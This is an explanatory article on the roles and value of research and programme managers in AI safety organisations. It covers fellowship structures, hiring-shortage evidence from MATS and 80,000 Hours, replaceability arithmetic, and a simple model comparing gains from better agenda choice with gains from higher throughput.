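# The value of research managers and programme managers in AI safety organisations

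## What research managers and programme managers do

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They work in the safety teams of companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in small nonprofits, in universities, and in fellowships, which are programmes of a few months that pair newcomers with experienced researchers. These organisations also need people who manage research instead of doing it. Research managers help researchers plan and finish projects, while programme managers run the programmes through which researchers enter the field. Since about 2023, people who hire for these organisations have said that good managers are harder to find than good researchers.

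A manager can add value in two ways. One is to improve the choice of research agenda, the connected set of questions and methods that a team pursues for a year or more. The other is to raise throughput, the amount of research of a given quality that the same people complete in a given time. Suppose a team spends two years on a method that turns out to be useless. A manager who got the team to finish in eighteen months would have saved it six months, while a manager who persuaded it to use a better method from the start would have saved the full two years. But persuasion only helps if someone can tell in advance which method is better. If nobody can, or if the available agendas are about equally good, a manager adds value mainly by raising throughput.

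Both ideas are older than most AI safety organisations. Jess Whittlestone (2013), in *Bringing it all together*, a post for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argued that managing researchers could do more good than being one. Her example was a manager who raises the output of ten researchers by 15% each, adding one and a half researchers' worth of work. The post also lists other benefits, including having someone who sees the bigger picture, sets priorities, and separates the important research from the merely interesting.

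The 15% is an assumption, and Whittlestone gives no figure for the value of better priorities. She also tells readers to estimate their counterfactual value by comparing themselves with whoever would otherwise hold the job, but she does not apply this to her own example. If the next candidate would have raised output by 10%, the better manager adds the equivalent of half a researcher rather than one and a half. Whittlestone expects the gap between candidates to be large, partly because universities pay managers less than businesses do and so struggle to attract good ones. She bases this on a conversation with one person, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

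### Five roles

"Manager" covers at least five roles in this field, which differ in what the person decides and is accountable for.

| Role | Decides | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Which agenda the team pursues, and which lines of work it starts or drops | The scientific worth of the results |
| People manager | Workloads, performance reviews, often hiring | How well the team's members perform and develop |
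| Research manager | Little alone; helps researchers plan, pace and finish projects | Progress on projects, and the support researchers get |
| Fellowship or technical programme manager | How the programme runs, and often who enters it | The quality of the intake and what becomes of it |
| Programme director at a funder | Which proposals receive money, and on which topics to invite them | The results of the whole set of grants |

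Decision rights, the authority to start, redirect or stop a line of research, belong to the research lead and, indirectly, to the funder. A funder's programme director seldom tells a team which experiment to run, but does decide which agendas get money for staff. MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 31 senior people in the field in 2024. In their report on those interviews, yams, Jones and colleagues write that funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals on a few existing research directions and fewer speculative new agendas. These funders were judging the value of agendas, though few people would think of them as research managers. 80,000 Hours likewise treats managing a philanthropic fund as a separate career, with its own review.

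In a small team, the same person often manages people and leads the research, but larger organisations can split the roles. In a comment under the MATS report, a co-author mentions, without giving details, that DeepMind has People Managers as distinct from Research Leads, as an example of making management posts easier to fill. Splitting the roles lets a team hire someone to look after eight people without also requiring them to have a scientific vision.

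### Titles that overlap

Job titles are a poor guide to which of these roles a person holds. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit that runs research fellowships, advertised a job starting in May 2026 as *Research Manager, AI Safety*. The job is 70% research management and 30% programme management, which includes designing reading groups and workshops and booking speakers. The research management share also includes interviewing fellowship applicants, which many would call programme work.

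CBAI has also advertised for a programme associate (*Research Program Associate, AI Safety*), who would build systems for matching fellows with mentors and tracking progress, but would not manage fellows day to day. CBAI's *Program Lead, AIxBio* describes a job directing the strategy of a fellowship on AI and biosecurity and recruiting its mentors. Of the three jobs, this last one probably has the most influence over research agendas, since mentors bring their agendas with them.

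MATS separates the two roles more clearly, at least on paper. Its *Program Manager* runs the application process, builds tests for applicants, measures what the programme achieves, and asks hiring managers and grantmakers what kinds of people they need. Its *Research Manager* works with fellows and mentors on their projects. A third role, *Senior Research Manager*, mostly involves managing people, initially three or four research managers. The senior manager is also responsible for whether the team's fellows reach their milestones and for the feedback from fellows and mentors.

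In practice, the two jobs overlap. In *About my Job*, a research manager who worked for MATS in London during 2025 and became a senior research manager reports spending less than half the working week on direct research management. They spent the rest managing other research managers and working on events, office space and internal projects.

Other employers use the title more broadly. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a three-month fellowship in London for people entering AI policy. Its *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* would look after around 15 of about 45 fellows, and help to design the programme, select the fellows and recruit their supervisors. Principles of Intelligence, which also runs fellowships, has sought a "Research Manager" to be responsible for planning, running and evaluating two entire programmes in 2026. By the definitions in the table, that person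 is a programme manager.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, defines the role narrowly. Its *Open Position* (2026) describes a part-time research manager for independent researchers. The job excludes line management, setting anyone's research direction, and running the programme.

### The division of labour in a fellowship

The research manager's role is most distinct in fellowships, because someone else already holds the scientific authority. The main MATS programme, for example, lasts twelve weeks, full time. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, it groups its places into streams, each built around a research agenda and led by one or more mentors. Applicants choose the streams that interest them, they and the streams rank each other, and a matching process uses the rankings to produce a single offer. So a fellow has usually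 committed to an agenda, in broad terms, before first meeting a research manager.

The fellow then carries out an independent project, writes a research plan midway through, and presents the work at the end. The mentor provides scientific guidance. In at least one large stream, described in MATS's *Summer 2026*, each project has a primary mentor who is the main decision-maker on key milestones. The research manager meets most fellows and mentors weekly, tracks progress, and helps remove obstacles to the project.

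Mentors' time is scarce. MATS tells applicants to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages. *What I like about MATS and research management*, written by a MATS research manager, puts the default at 30 minutes. Both figures are between 1% and 3% of a 40-hour week, and much can go wrong during the rest of it. The research manager prefers the title "research coach", because the mentor deals with the research and the coach with everything else, from career plans to sleep.

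The London manager in *About my Job* describes a job that involves more science. Guidance on the research still comes mainly from mentors, but this manager also tries to challenge fellows' plans and their theory of change, their account of how the work would reduce risk. The manager warns that too much encouragement and too little criticism early on can lead a fellow to run uninformative experiments. MATS allows both versions of the job. It invites research managers to specialise in theory, engineering, management or communication, and those who choose theory give fellows feedback on research direction.

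A research manager can influence what a fellow works on but can't decide it. This influence is mostly over projects and experiments, and much less over agendas, which come from the mentor. GovAI involves its research managers earlier. Its fellows spend their first two weeks working out which project would be most valuable, with input from a supervisor, a research manager and the wider organisation, then work on it for ten weeks.

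CLR's advert describes the research manager as a thinking partner on direction and "not a decision-maker", yet the managing director will judge the postholder partly on whether they are steering researchers in a productive direction. CLR seems to want the research manager to improve researchers' choices of direction through persuasion alone. That may be reasonable, but it is harder to do, and to assess, than keeping projects on schedule.

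### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

People in the field often describe talent with three labels from the 2024 MATS report. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment and originate research directions. Iterators are strong experimentalists who work in fast feedback loops, using each result to decide what to run next. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work as communicators, project managers and people managers. Yams and colleagues cite well-known researchers as examples of Connectors (Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger) and Iterators (Ethan Perez, Neel Nanda). They name no individual Amplifiers, but they say that Amplifiers staff most organisations that recruit and train people for the field, including MATS.

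These types are loose. According to the report, abilities converge with experience and few people fit only one type. The report also presents the interviews as a distilled consensus and keeps every interviewee anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many people held any particular view.

According to the report, an Amplifier rarely generates research ideas and often serves as lieutenant to someone with stronger research taste, which is the ability to pick promising questions and experiments before the results are in. Several interviewees at growing organisations were looking for an Amplifier who also had research vision. They found that people with vision and taste seemed reluctant to compromise, so they decided to prioritise collaborative skills, since existing leaders could supply the taste. This approach makes sense as long as those leaders have good taste.

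The paper calls an Amplifier's impact multiplicative. Taken literally, this means that an Amplifier's value depends on the value of the work they multiply. Doubling the output of a team with a worthless agenda achieves nothing. Even a manager who never expresses an opinion about research therefore chooses an agenda when deciding whom to work for.

### Two definitions of the job

80,000 Hours returned to the subject in October 2021 with a short career review, *Research management*. According to the review, research managers multiply the impact of researchers by prioritising projects within an institution, coordinating research, raising funds and producing communications. Some managers, usually former researchers, also help set an organisation's strategy. 80,000 Hours rated the path "sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit. It labelled its investigation shallow, so the review is better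 evidence of how people thought about the role than of how much the role achieves.

MATS, by comparison, describes a research manager as mainly supporting people, by keeping fellows productive, helping them improve, and getting projects from conception to completion. CBAI is more explicit, warning applicants that mentors and fellows own the research directions and objectives. It measures a research manager's success by what the fellows go on to accomplish.

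80,000 Hours and MATS define the role using different assumptions about how managers add value, and neither organisation argues for its assumption. The 80,000 Hours definition suggests that managers add value by choosing well among projects, whereas the MATS definition suggests that the projects are already chosen when the manager arrives, and that the manager's job is to increase research output and help researchers develop.

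Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of institution each had in mind. Whittlestone's model in 2013 was a small institute that ran its own unconventional projects and needed somebody to track and prioritise them. A fellowship hosts other people's agendas, so it would be strange for a MATS research manager to overrule a mentor on the subject MATS recruited that mentor for. A nonprofit of twenty or thirty researchers with several projects competing for the same staff is more like the institute, and a manager there may well have to choose between projects. It is therefore risky to apply evidence from one setting to the other. A fellowship can show that its research managers help people finish projects without showing whether a manager could pick better ones, and an employer who complains of a shortage of managers could mean either kind.

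## Are managers scarcer than researchers?

Employers who say they can't find managers may be trying to fill any of three roles. Some want a senior researcher who can supervise junior ones. Some want a research manager, who need not be a strong researcher. Others want a senior operations person, such as a chief operating officer or a chief of staff, to run the non-research side of the organisation. People in the field often talk about shortages in these roles as if they were one. There is reasonable evidence that supervisors and senior operations staff are hard to find. The evidence on research managers is thinner, and nearly all of it comes from MATS, which employs them.

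### From too few jobs to too few managers

In 2023, the founder of a new research organisation, who had just opened a hiring round, guessed that AI safety had between two and twenty capable people for every available place. The low figure counted people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high figure included people who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. The founder based this guess only on impressions from various selection rounds, and wanted more organisations to absorb the surplus. The founder had also worried about finding operations staff, but found plenty.

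A surplus of applicants is compatible with a shortage of managers. If organisations lacked people to manage new recruits, many applicants would go unhired while employers complained that they couldn't grow. But a lack of funding would have the same effect, and in 2023 many people in the field blamed a lack of funding.

By 2024 some employers wanted managers more than researchers. Yams and colleagues interviewed 31 people, for between 30 minutes and two hours each, and then ranked what each type of employer wanted. The rankings mostly use their three types of worker, and managers are the type they call Amplifiers.

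| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Amplifiers rank first in only one row. The large companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted people to run them. The smallest organisations were short of money, and their founders could usually manage a handful of people themselves. The need for someone to manage people and projects seemed to appear as an organisation approached about 20 staff, which makes sense, since a founder who can manage six people will struggle with 20. This finding is much narrower than "managers are scarcer than researchers". yams and colleagues also warn that the ranking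 holds only for the time they made it, and their interviewees disagreed about what the field would need later.

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS and a co-author of that report, gave much the same account in January 2026. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that Amplifiers were the most wanted type at organisations of 10 to 30 staff, but that Iterators were still the most wanted across the field. He expects Amplifiers to overtake Iterators within a year or two, depending on how fast AI takes over technical work. On another podcast, Into AI Safety, he called Amplifiers the "dominant hiring need" at organisations of 10 to 30 staff, and almost as sought after as Iterators at larger companies. Kidd seems to be drawing on the 2024 interviews in both conversations, so they probably shouldn't count as new evidence.

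MATS ran a new round of interviews in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Employers still strongly preferred Iterators. Demand for Amplifiers was growing, especially in governance and policy, where organisations wanted people to run projects across institutions and turn technical work into action. But the main shortage MATS reported was of senior researchers who could supervise.

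### Senior researchers who can supervise

According to MATS, more talented junior researchers are entering the field than organisations can absorb. Even with funding, a senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality of mentoring drops. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set an agenda and work alone. Kidd similarly says in The Cognitive Revolution that once an organisation has grown quickly to a certain size, it asks whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management, and whether they could soon take on some of the managing.

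The managers in short supply are researchers who can look at a junior colleague's experiment and see what is wrong with it. Someone who has managed software projects for fifteen years but has never done research can't fill that gap. They might still ease it by taking over the parts of supervision that don't need scientific judgement, so that a senior researcher has time to supervise more people. The interviews don't show whether this would raise output.

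Some of the larger, well-established organisations in the 2025 interviews were an exception. They had room to take on more people, but internal rules on headcount held them back. Another manager would not have helped them much, unless that manager was good at getting rules changed.

### Research managers

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, a January 2026 newsletter piece summarising a conversation with Kidd, makes the most direct claim that research managers are scarce, calling research management a "substantial bottleneck". It says the roles require some familiarity with AI safety research, strong interpersonal skills and management experience, but most people who care enough about AI safety to learn the research would rather do it than manage it. It adds that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers, people managers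 and executive coaches can all do well. It gives no figures for vacancies, applicants or time to hire.

In The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd gives a slightly different explanation. Amplifiers are hard to hire, he says, because employers want great people managers who also have the necessary research experience, so "you're trying to hit two bullseyes". The two accounts are compatible, since "some research experience" is well short of "great researcher". But how scarce these candidates are depends on how much experience employers require. If they want someone who could have led the research, they are looking for the same scarce supervisors as everyone else. If they would accept an executive coach with a few months of reading, they have many people to choose from, and it is odd that the posts stay empty.

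The evidence is slightly better for programme managers. In *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, one unnamed expert reports having a much harder time finding good programme managers than good researchers, because fewer candidates are interested. This compares the two roles directly and comes from someone who hires for both, but it is one person's experience.

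In April 2026, some people who run training programmes for the field gave a rougher comparison, based on recent hiring rounds at organisations they did not name. They reported that a research vacancy would attract dozens of qualified applicants. A non-research vacancy might attract hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people who were competent, committed to the mission and knew enough about AI safety. If these numbers are anywhere near typical, the difference is large. However, "non-research" here covers programme managers together with recruiters, grantmakers, operations staff and people who start student groups, so the comparison doesn't show how hard it is to hire a research manager. The same people were also launching a residency to train generalists, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage, although they presumably launched it because they believed in the shortage.

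### Senior operations staff

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* summarises a 2025 survey of 38 people who run organisations in the field. It reports that these leaders found it hard to hire great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The list includes neither research managers nor researchers.

This is at most weak evidence against a shortage of research managers. It shows only that research management did not come up often enough for 80,000 Hours to mention it in a short newsletter, which gives neither the wording of the question nor the number of people who gave each answer. Many of the 38 may also never have tried to hire a research manager. A policy organisation with eight staff, for example, would have no reason to.

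The 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours puts senior management and operations at the top. It cites two surveys, the charity's own and one by a grantmaker, in which organisations had struggled most to fill posts such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations, and senior programme or people manager. The review does not give the size of either survey. The charity's own may well be the survey of 38 leaders, in which case the review and the newsletter differ in emphasis. The newsletter reassures readers that they don't need more than ten years of experience to contribute, while the review describes a top candidate as someone who has led operations as an organisation grew from a handful of staff to 30, or from 30 to 100.

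Chiefs of staff and research managers both make other people more productive. But a chief of staff usually works for the chief executive, running a hiring round or drafting public statements so that the executive can think about strategy. A shortage of chiefs of staff therefore does not show that research teams lack people to keep their projects on track. Kidd himself makes this distinction on Into AI Safety, where he complains that people in effective altruism, the movement from which much of AI safety grew, have for years called everything other than research "operations". He likens an Amplifier to a technical program manager at a software company, who may not write much code but has to understand it.

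### What job advertisements add

80,000 Hours' job board listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026, each tagged with the main skills it required. Of these, 43% were tagged research, 19% operations and 14% management. Only 148 postings (4%) were tagged both research and management, about as many as were tagged both operations and management.

Advertised research jobs outnumber management jobs by about three to one, roughly as one would expect if most managers look after several people. This ratio doesn't show which jobs are harder to fill. A shortage is the gap between the number of people employers want and the number they can get, and advertisements only measure how many they want. Even that measure is imperfect, because organisations often fill senior posts through private networks and one advertisement may cover several jobs.

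There were also 349 postings for leaders, with titles such as director, head or chief. Just over half had the management tag, and fewer than one in ten had the research tag. This is consistent with organisations looking for people to run them rather than for more scientists in charge. But it is weak evidence about research managers, whose job titles would mostly fall outside this group.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

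The samples are small (31 interviews, 38 survey responses and 23 more interviews). There are not many AI safety organisations, so the samples may cover a decent share of the people who hire, and probably include some people more than once. The sources don't report how many people gave each answer. One person conducted and analysed all of the late 2025 interviews, and MATS acknowledges that the result is a synthesis of impressions.

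The sources also depend on each other. Kidd co-wrote the 2024 report, helped direct the 2025 one and gave both podcast interviews, and the newsletter piece on overlooked roles reports his views. On Into AI Safety, he says he has been trying to interest 80,000 Hours in the Amplifier as a career type. The reports from 80,000 Hours and MATS that research managers are scarce are therefore closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

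Both organisations have an interest in recruiting managers. MATS needs research managers for its own fellowship, while 80,000 Hours runs a job board, advises people on careers, and ends its review by urging readers to apply. This matters less than it might seem, because MATS mainly trains researchers, and a shortage of researchers would suit it better. It deserves some credit for telling its funders that the field needs more managers.

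Nobody has published the numbers that would settle the question, though employers must have them. These include how long a research manager post stays open compared with a researcher post at the same organisation, how many applicants met the hiring standard for each, and how many turned down an offer. Kidd says on Into AI Safety that MATS recently hired 2% to 3% of applicants for its operations jobs, which he takes as a sign that good operations people do apply. But the MATS fellowship is similarly selective. Kidd says on The Cognitive Revolution that it took 4% or 5% of applicants in a recent round. Acceptance rates mostly reflect how many people apply, so they can't show which kind of person is scarcer.

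### Plenty of managers elsewhere

Yams and colleagues (2024) write that Amplifiers are in good supply in the general workforce, and that organisations often succeed in hiring them with little previous exposure to AI safety. Because business courses teach the relevant skills and ordinary jobs develop them, they wonder whether the field needs to train Amplifiers at all. But they also report that too few Amplifiers come from other fields, and too few researchers move into management, to meet demand.

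Both statements can be true if something stops the supply from reaching employers, and lack of interest is the obvious candidate. People come to AI safety because they want to work on the problem, and most routes into the field lead to research. By one estimate, more than twenty research fellowships would train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, compared with roughly 300 in programmes for other kinds of work. Kidd says that relatively few MATS alumni have gone into Amplifier roles. Status probably plays a part too. Kidd's operations staff have told him that people at some AI safety offices look disappointed when they hear what the staff do.

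Pay is another possible explanation for the shortage. 80,000 Hours says salaries in the field are often good by nonprofit standards, but that experienced managers might earn more elsewhere. Kidd says on Into AI Safety that the market pays operations staff much less than technical staff, and that MATS follows the market, with some extra incentives for people who take on project management. He is talking about operations rather than research management, and none of these sources compares salaries for research managers. But if a manager can earn considerably more at a technology company and gets less respect in AI safety than researchers do, a shortage is unsurprising.

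Employers would reply that most outside managers can't do the job because they lack context. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons why context matters. A manager has to set priorities on the leadership's behalf, and people who think humanity may not survive the next decade set priorities differently from an ordinary nonprofit. Small teams depend on shared values. And teaching a newcomer takes time that busy staff feel they don't have.

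If that is right, good managers from outside the field won't ease the shortage until somebody trains them. If it is exaggerated, employers are causing part of the shortage by rejecting people who would have coped. Experienced applicants from outside complain of being turned away on their CVs alone. The 2024 finding that organisations often succeed with such hires suggests that at least some posts don't need much context, and 80,000 Hours accepts that the bar is lower for well-defined jobs such as setting up IT systems. Research management probably falls between those jobs and the ones that need a lot of context.

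### From "hard to fill" to "more valuable"

Even if managers are harder to find than researchers, it doesn't follow that a manager does more good than a researcher, though career advice tends to assume so. The 38 leaders also had trouble finding Mandarin speakers and knowledgeable European citizens, but nobody concludes from this that speaking Mandarin is worth more than doing good research.

How hard a post is to fill depends on how many people employers want, how many would accept the salary on offer, and how high employers' standards are. Only the first of these has much to do with the value of the work. If half the people who enjoy managing lost interest in AI safety, managers would become much scarcer, but each manager's work would be worth about as much as before.

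Pay is weaker evidence of a manager shortage among nonprofits than in most industries. A company that loses a great deal of money because it lacks a manager will offer more until someone accepts, so an employer who has complained of a shortage for two years without raising the salary might not value the post very highly. But a nonprofit sells nothing and has to justify its salaries to funders and its other staff, so it could fail to offer more for a manager it badly needs. Some employers may also have raised salaries and still be unable to find anyone.

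The bar depends partly on how employers design the job. An organisation that insists on one person with both research experience and a talent for managing people will search for a long time. If it split the job, as Google does and MATS tries to, its shortage might shrink considerably without anyone new entering the field.

A more serious problem is that employers can only report the needs they notice, and their existing research agenda shapes what they notice. Most small research organisations grew up around one founder's ideas, and yams and colleagues found that such organisations had very little demand for more Connectors. This is understandable, because a founder who is confident in an idea wants people to carry it out. If the idea is mediocre, the most valuable hire would be someone who could persuade the founder to drop it, but no founder is going to advertise for that person. A survey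 of employers will therefore detect demand for more research output much more readily than demand for better agendas, however valuable better agendas would be.

MATS seems to have noticed a version of this in its 2025 interviews, where employers mostly wanted Iterators to work on existing agendas. MATS nevertheless concludes that, for the field as a whole, training people who set agendas may have higher expected value than training more people to work on existing ones. It gives little argument for this, and the comparison is with researchers who carry out agendas, not with managers. Still, MATS collects evidence on hiring needs and doesn't treat those needs as a measure of value. Similarly, the people who compared applicants in April 2026 called generalists the tighter constraint but declined to say that generalists matter more than researchers.

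A better argument from scarcity to value is that managers and researchers need each other to get anything done. If a team can't use another researcher until it has another manager, an extra researcher adds nothing, while an extra manager makes several researchers useful at once. Managers are then more valuable because they are scarce. This may be close to the truth for supervisors, since MATS describes organisations that have money and applicants but still can't grow. Nobody has shown that it holds for research managers, and a team without one may just run a bit late. Showing it would require finding teams that could take on another two or three people if they had a research manager, and the interviews don't report any.

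### What one more manager changes

Someone deciding whether to become a manager has a slightly different question, which is what would happen if they didn't. Economists and career advisers call this replaceability. Let v be the value a person would add in a post, compared with leaving it empty. Let u be the value that the next-best candidate would add, and p the probability that the post would otherwise stay empty. By taking the job, the person adds

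v − (1 − p)u.

Suppose a research post has v = 10, and the runner-up would add 9 and would certainly have been hired otherwise. The person who takes the post adds only 1. Suppose a management post has v = 6, the runner-up would add 5, and there is an even chance that nobody suitable would otherwise have been found. The person who takes that post adds 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, so taking it makes more difference even though the post is worth less. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the management post had v = 1.5 and the runner-up would add 1.25, with the same even chance, the person who took it would add a little under 0.9, which is less than the research post's 1.

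Scarcity raises p, the chance that the post would stay empty, and probably widens the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up, but it can't be used to estimate v. Almost everything employers have reported is about p, so even if all of it is true, we still don't know whether a research manager adds 6 or 1.5.

The sum also leaves out what the person would have done instead. When a promising researcher becomes a manager, the field loses a researcher, though by the same reasoning that loss may be small if other good people are waiting to take their place. Hiring a project manager from a bank takes no one away from AI safety, which is a reason to favour outsiders if they can learn the context with reasonable effort.

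If several organisations are looking for managers, the runner-up for one job will probably get another, displacing someone else in turn. This chain of displacements ends when someone either fills a post that would have stayed empty or leaves the field. During a real shortage it should usually end with a filled post, so one more good manager means roughly one more manager at work, even if their own employer had an excellent second choice. That last post may not be very important, though, and the chain ends early if no organisation thinks the runner-up is good enough to hire. With researchers, if the 2023 guess about the surplus still holds, the chain is more likely to end with a capable person going back to another industry.

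This advantage shrinks as people act on it. There are few technical organisations of 10 to 30 staff, and each might need one or two research managers. Even a severe shortage could therefore amount to a few dozen people, whom a handful of training programmes could supply within a couple of years. But Kidd says that Anthropic's alignment science team has been tripling each year, and that MATS and FAR AI, another nonprofit, have been doubling. At that pace the field would keep needing new managers, unless the money or the need for human researchers ran out first. Anyone retraining as a manager today has to guess what employers will lack in two or three years, and employers have only a short record of predicting this. A reader who asked MATS how well the 2024 report had held up was told that nobody had formally checked.

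## A simple model of what a manager adds

Hiring evidence can show that a manager's post is hard to fill, but not how much a team gains from filling it. The gain depends on how many researchers the manager affects, how much more work they finish, and whether they end up on a better agenda. The model below combines these factors. It is an illustration made for this reference, not a published result, and its numbers are meant to show which unknowns matter most.

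A team has n researchers. Each completes t units of research a year, and each unit is worth v. (In the previous section v was the value a person adds in a post. From here on it is the value of a unit of research.) The team's work is worth

n × t × v.

A manager can raise n by a share h, for example by keeping people from leaving or by freeing a senior researcher to take on another junior. A manager can also raise t, the throughput per person, by a share g, and can multiply v by a factor R by getting the team onto a better agenda. Together these changes make the team's work worth (1 + h)(1 + g)R times as much as before.

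Founders Pledge's *Giving multipliers report* uses a similar calculation to rate organisations that raise money for charities. It multiplies three factors: the money moved per dollar spent, the opportunity cost of the staff's labour, and the quality of the charities that receive the money. A manager's labour also has an opportunity cost, since the manager might otherwise have done research.

### Spread and accuracy

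In this model, the values of agendas follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. This is a reasonable guess if an agenda's value is the product of several factors, such as the importance of the problem, the chance that the method works and the chance that anyone uses the results. A lognormal distribution also excludes agendas with negative value, which causes problems later.

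The agenda spread, σ, is the standard deviation of those logarithms. If someone draws two agendas at random, the better one is typically worth about 1.3 times as much as the worse one at σ = 0.3, about 2.6 times as much at σ = 1, and nearly seven times as much at σ = 2.

Judgement accuracy, r, is the correlation between how valuable an agenda looks and how valuable it is, both on the log scale. Correlations are hard to picture, but this one converts into the chance of picking the better of two agendas:

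1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

At r = 0.5, a research lead has a two in three chance of ranking two agendas correctly. Wuensch (2015), in the teaching note *CL*, credits the formula to Dunlap and applies it to Karl Pearson's data on the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.40. The taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time. A research lead with r = 0.4 therefore ranks two agendas about as well as someone who guesses which of two sons is taller by looking at their fathers.

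An accuracy of 0.5 also allows for large errors. The variance of the chooser's errors is then three times that of the true values, according to a conversion in *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021).

### Choosing the better-looking of two agendas

Suppose a team must choose between agendas A and B, and chooses the one that looks better. R is the expected value of that choice divided by the expected value of a random choice.

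1. A random pick is worth the average agenda, E[v], where E stands for expected value.
2. The team takes A when A looks better and B when B looks better. These cases mirror each other, so the expected value of the pick is twice the part that comes from taking A. R is therefore 2 × E[A's value, counted only when A looks better] ÷ E[v].
3. The fraction in step 2 is the chance that A looks better, with each possible value of A weighted by its size. Weighting a lognormal distribution by size moves the bell curve of its logarithm up by σ standard deviations and leaves the width alone. Since looks correlate with log value at r, A's looks move up by rσ standard deviations. B's looks stay where they were.
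4. What remains is the chance that a draw from a bell curve centred on rσ beats a draw from one centred on zero, when both have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the draws has mean rσ and standard deviation √2, so the chance is Φ(rσ/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

So

R = 2Φ(rσ/√2).

Step 4 is an ordinary calculation. According to Wuensch, McGraw and Wong used it to find that a randomly selected American man is taller than a randomly selected woman 92% of the time.

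| Agenda spread σ | R at r = 0.2 | R at r = 0.5 | R with perfect judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.52 | 1.84 |

R can't exceed 2, however large the spread, because a random pick gets half the agendas' combined value on average, and the better agenda can't be worth more than the two together.

Spread and accuracy enter the formula only as the product rσ. If agendas differ enormously but nobody can tell which are better, the product is small and choosing hardly helps. The product can be thought of as the spread in a good forecaster's predictions, as opposed to the spread in outcomes. In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), Daniel and Todd make a similar distinction between how far a random person's performance is from the average and how much output comes from the people who looked most promising beforehand.

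A 25% gain in throughput is worth as much as the choice between two agendas when R = 1.25, which happens when rσ is about 0.45. If r = 0.5, σ must be 0.9, which means the better agenda in a typical pair is worth about 2.4 times as much as the worse one. If r = 0.2, σ must be 2.25, and the better agenda is worth more than eight times as much.

Two agendas is a short menu, though. With k agendas, the same reasoning asks how often one raised draw beats k − 1 ordinary ones, which gives

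R = k·E[Φ(Y + rσ)^(k−1)],

where Y is a standard normal variable. Since the expectation is a probability, R can't exceed k. At r = 0.5 and σ = 1, R rises from 1.28 with two agendas to 1.67 with five, 1.99 with ten and 2.33 with twenty. With five agendas the break-even with a 25% throughput gain falls to an rσ of about 0.2, less than half of what it was with two. So the comparison between the two channels depends a good deal on how many serious options a team has, and a team whose staff know one method may have only one or two.

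The value of a longer menu also depends on how project quality is distributed. *Organizational Selection of Innovation* (2024) models an organisation choosing among projects whose quality is uniform between −5 and 5. The best project has an expected quality of about 4.5 with 20 candidates and 4.9 with 100, so adding eighty candidates adds only about 0.4. A uniform distribution has a ceiling and a lognormal one doesn't, which is why longer menus keep adding value in the lognormal model. It is hard to say whether real agendas have such a ceiling.

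Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove that when the share of options selected stays fixed, shrinking the chooser's errors never lowers the average value of the selected options, for any distribution of values and errors. A team with room for one agenda roughly meets the fixed-share condition.

When a funder supports every proposal it judges to be above a quality bar, some error in its judgements can raise the average quality of what it funds. Lu and Smits show that this happens if proposals' values and the errors in judging them are independent and normally distributed, and a perfect judge would accept more than about 80% of proposals. The errors wrongly exclude many proposals that were worth funding but below average. The funder therefore does less good overall even as its average grant improves, so average grant quality is a poor test of how well its programme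 directors choose.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased, because a high estimate is partly due to luck. R measures the chosen agenda's true value, not its estimated value. At σ = 1 and r = 0.5, a team that took its estimates at face value would expect its pick to be 84% better than the average of the two agendas, but the real improvement is 28%.

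Using a single r also assumes that the chooser judges poor and outstanding agendas equally accurately. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which compares forecasts of how much money ventures would raise, argues that when returns are skewed, accuracy at the decisive margin may matter more than overall correlation. Someone who reliably spots hopeless agendas but can't tell a good one from a superb one could have a fairly high r and still miss most of the value.

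### What the team would have chosen anyway

The comparison so far has been with a random choice of agenda, which overstates what managers add. Teams without a manager still have a research lead, who has views and probably some ability to judge agendas.

Suppose the lead would have chosen with r = 0.4, and the manager raises this to 0.5. At σ = 1, R rises from 1.22 to 1.28, a gain of about 4%. At σ = 2, it rises from 1.43 to 1.52, a gain of about 6%. Most of the value of good judgement was already there without the manager. Similarly, g should count only the throughput that the manager adds, because a lead without a manager still chases deadlines and reads drafts.

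The manager can make this difference without having better taste than the lead. If both have r = 0.4 and their errors are unrelated, averaging their opinions halves the variance of the error and raises r to about 0.53. But two people who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues will make many of the same mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.5, r rises to only 0.45. This is some reason to want a manager from outside the lead's circle, though an outsider who knows little about the field may have an r well below 0.4.

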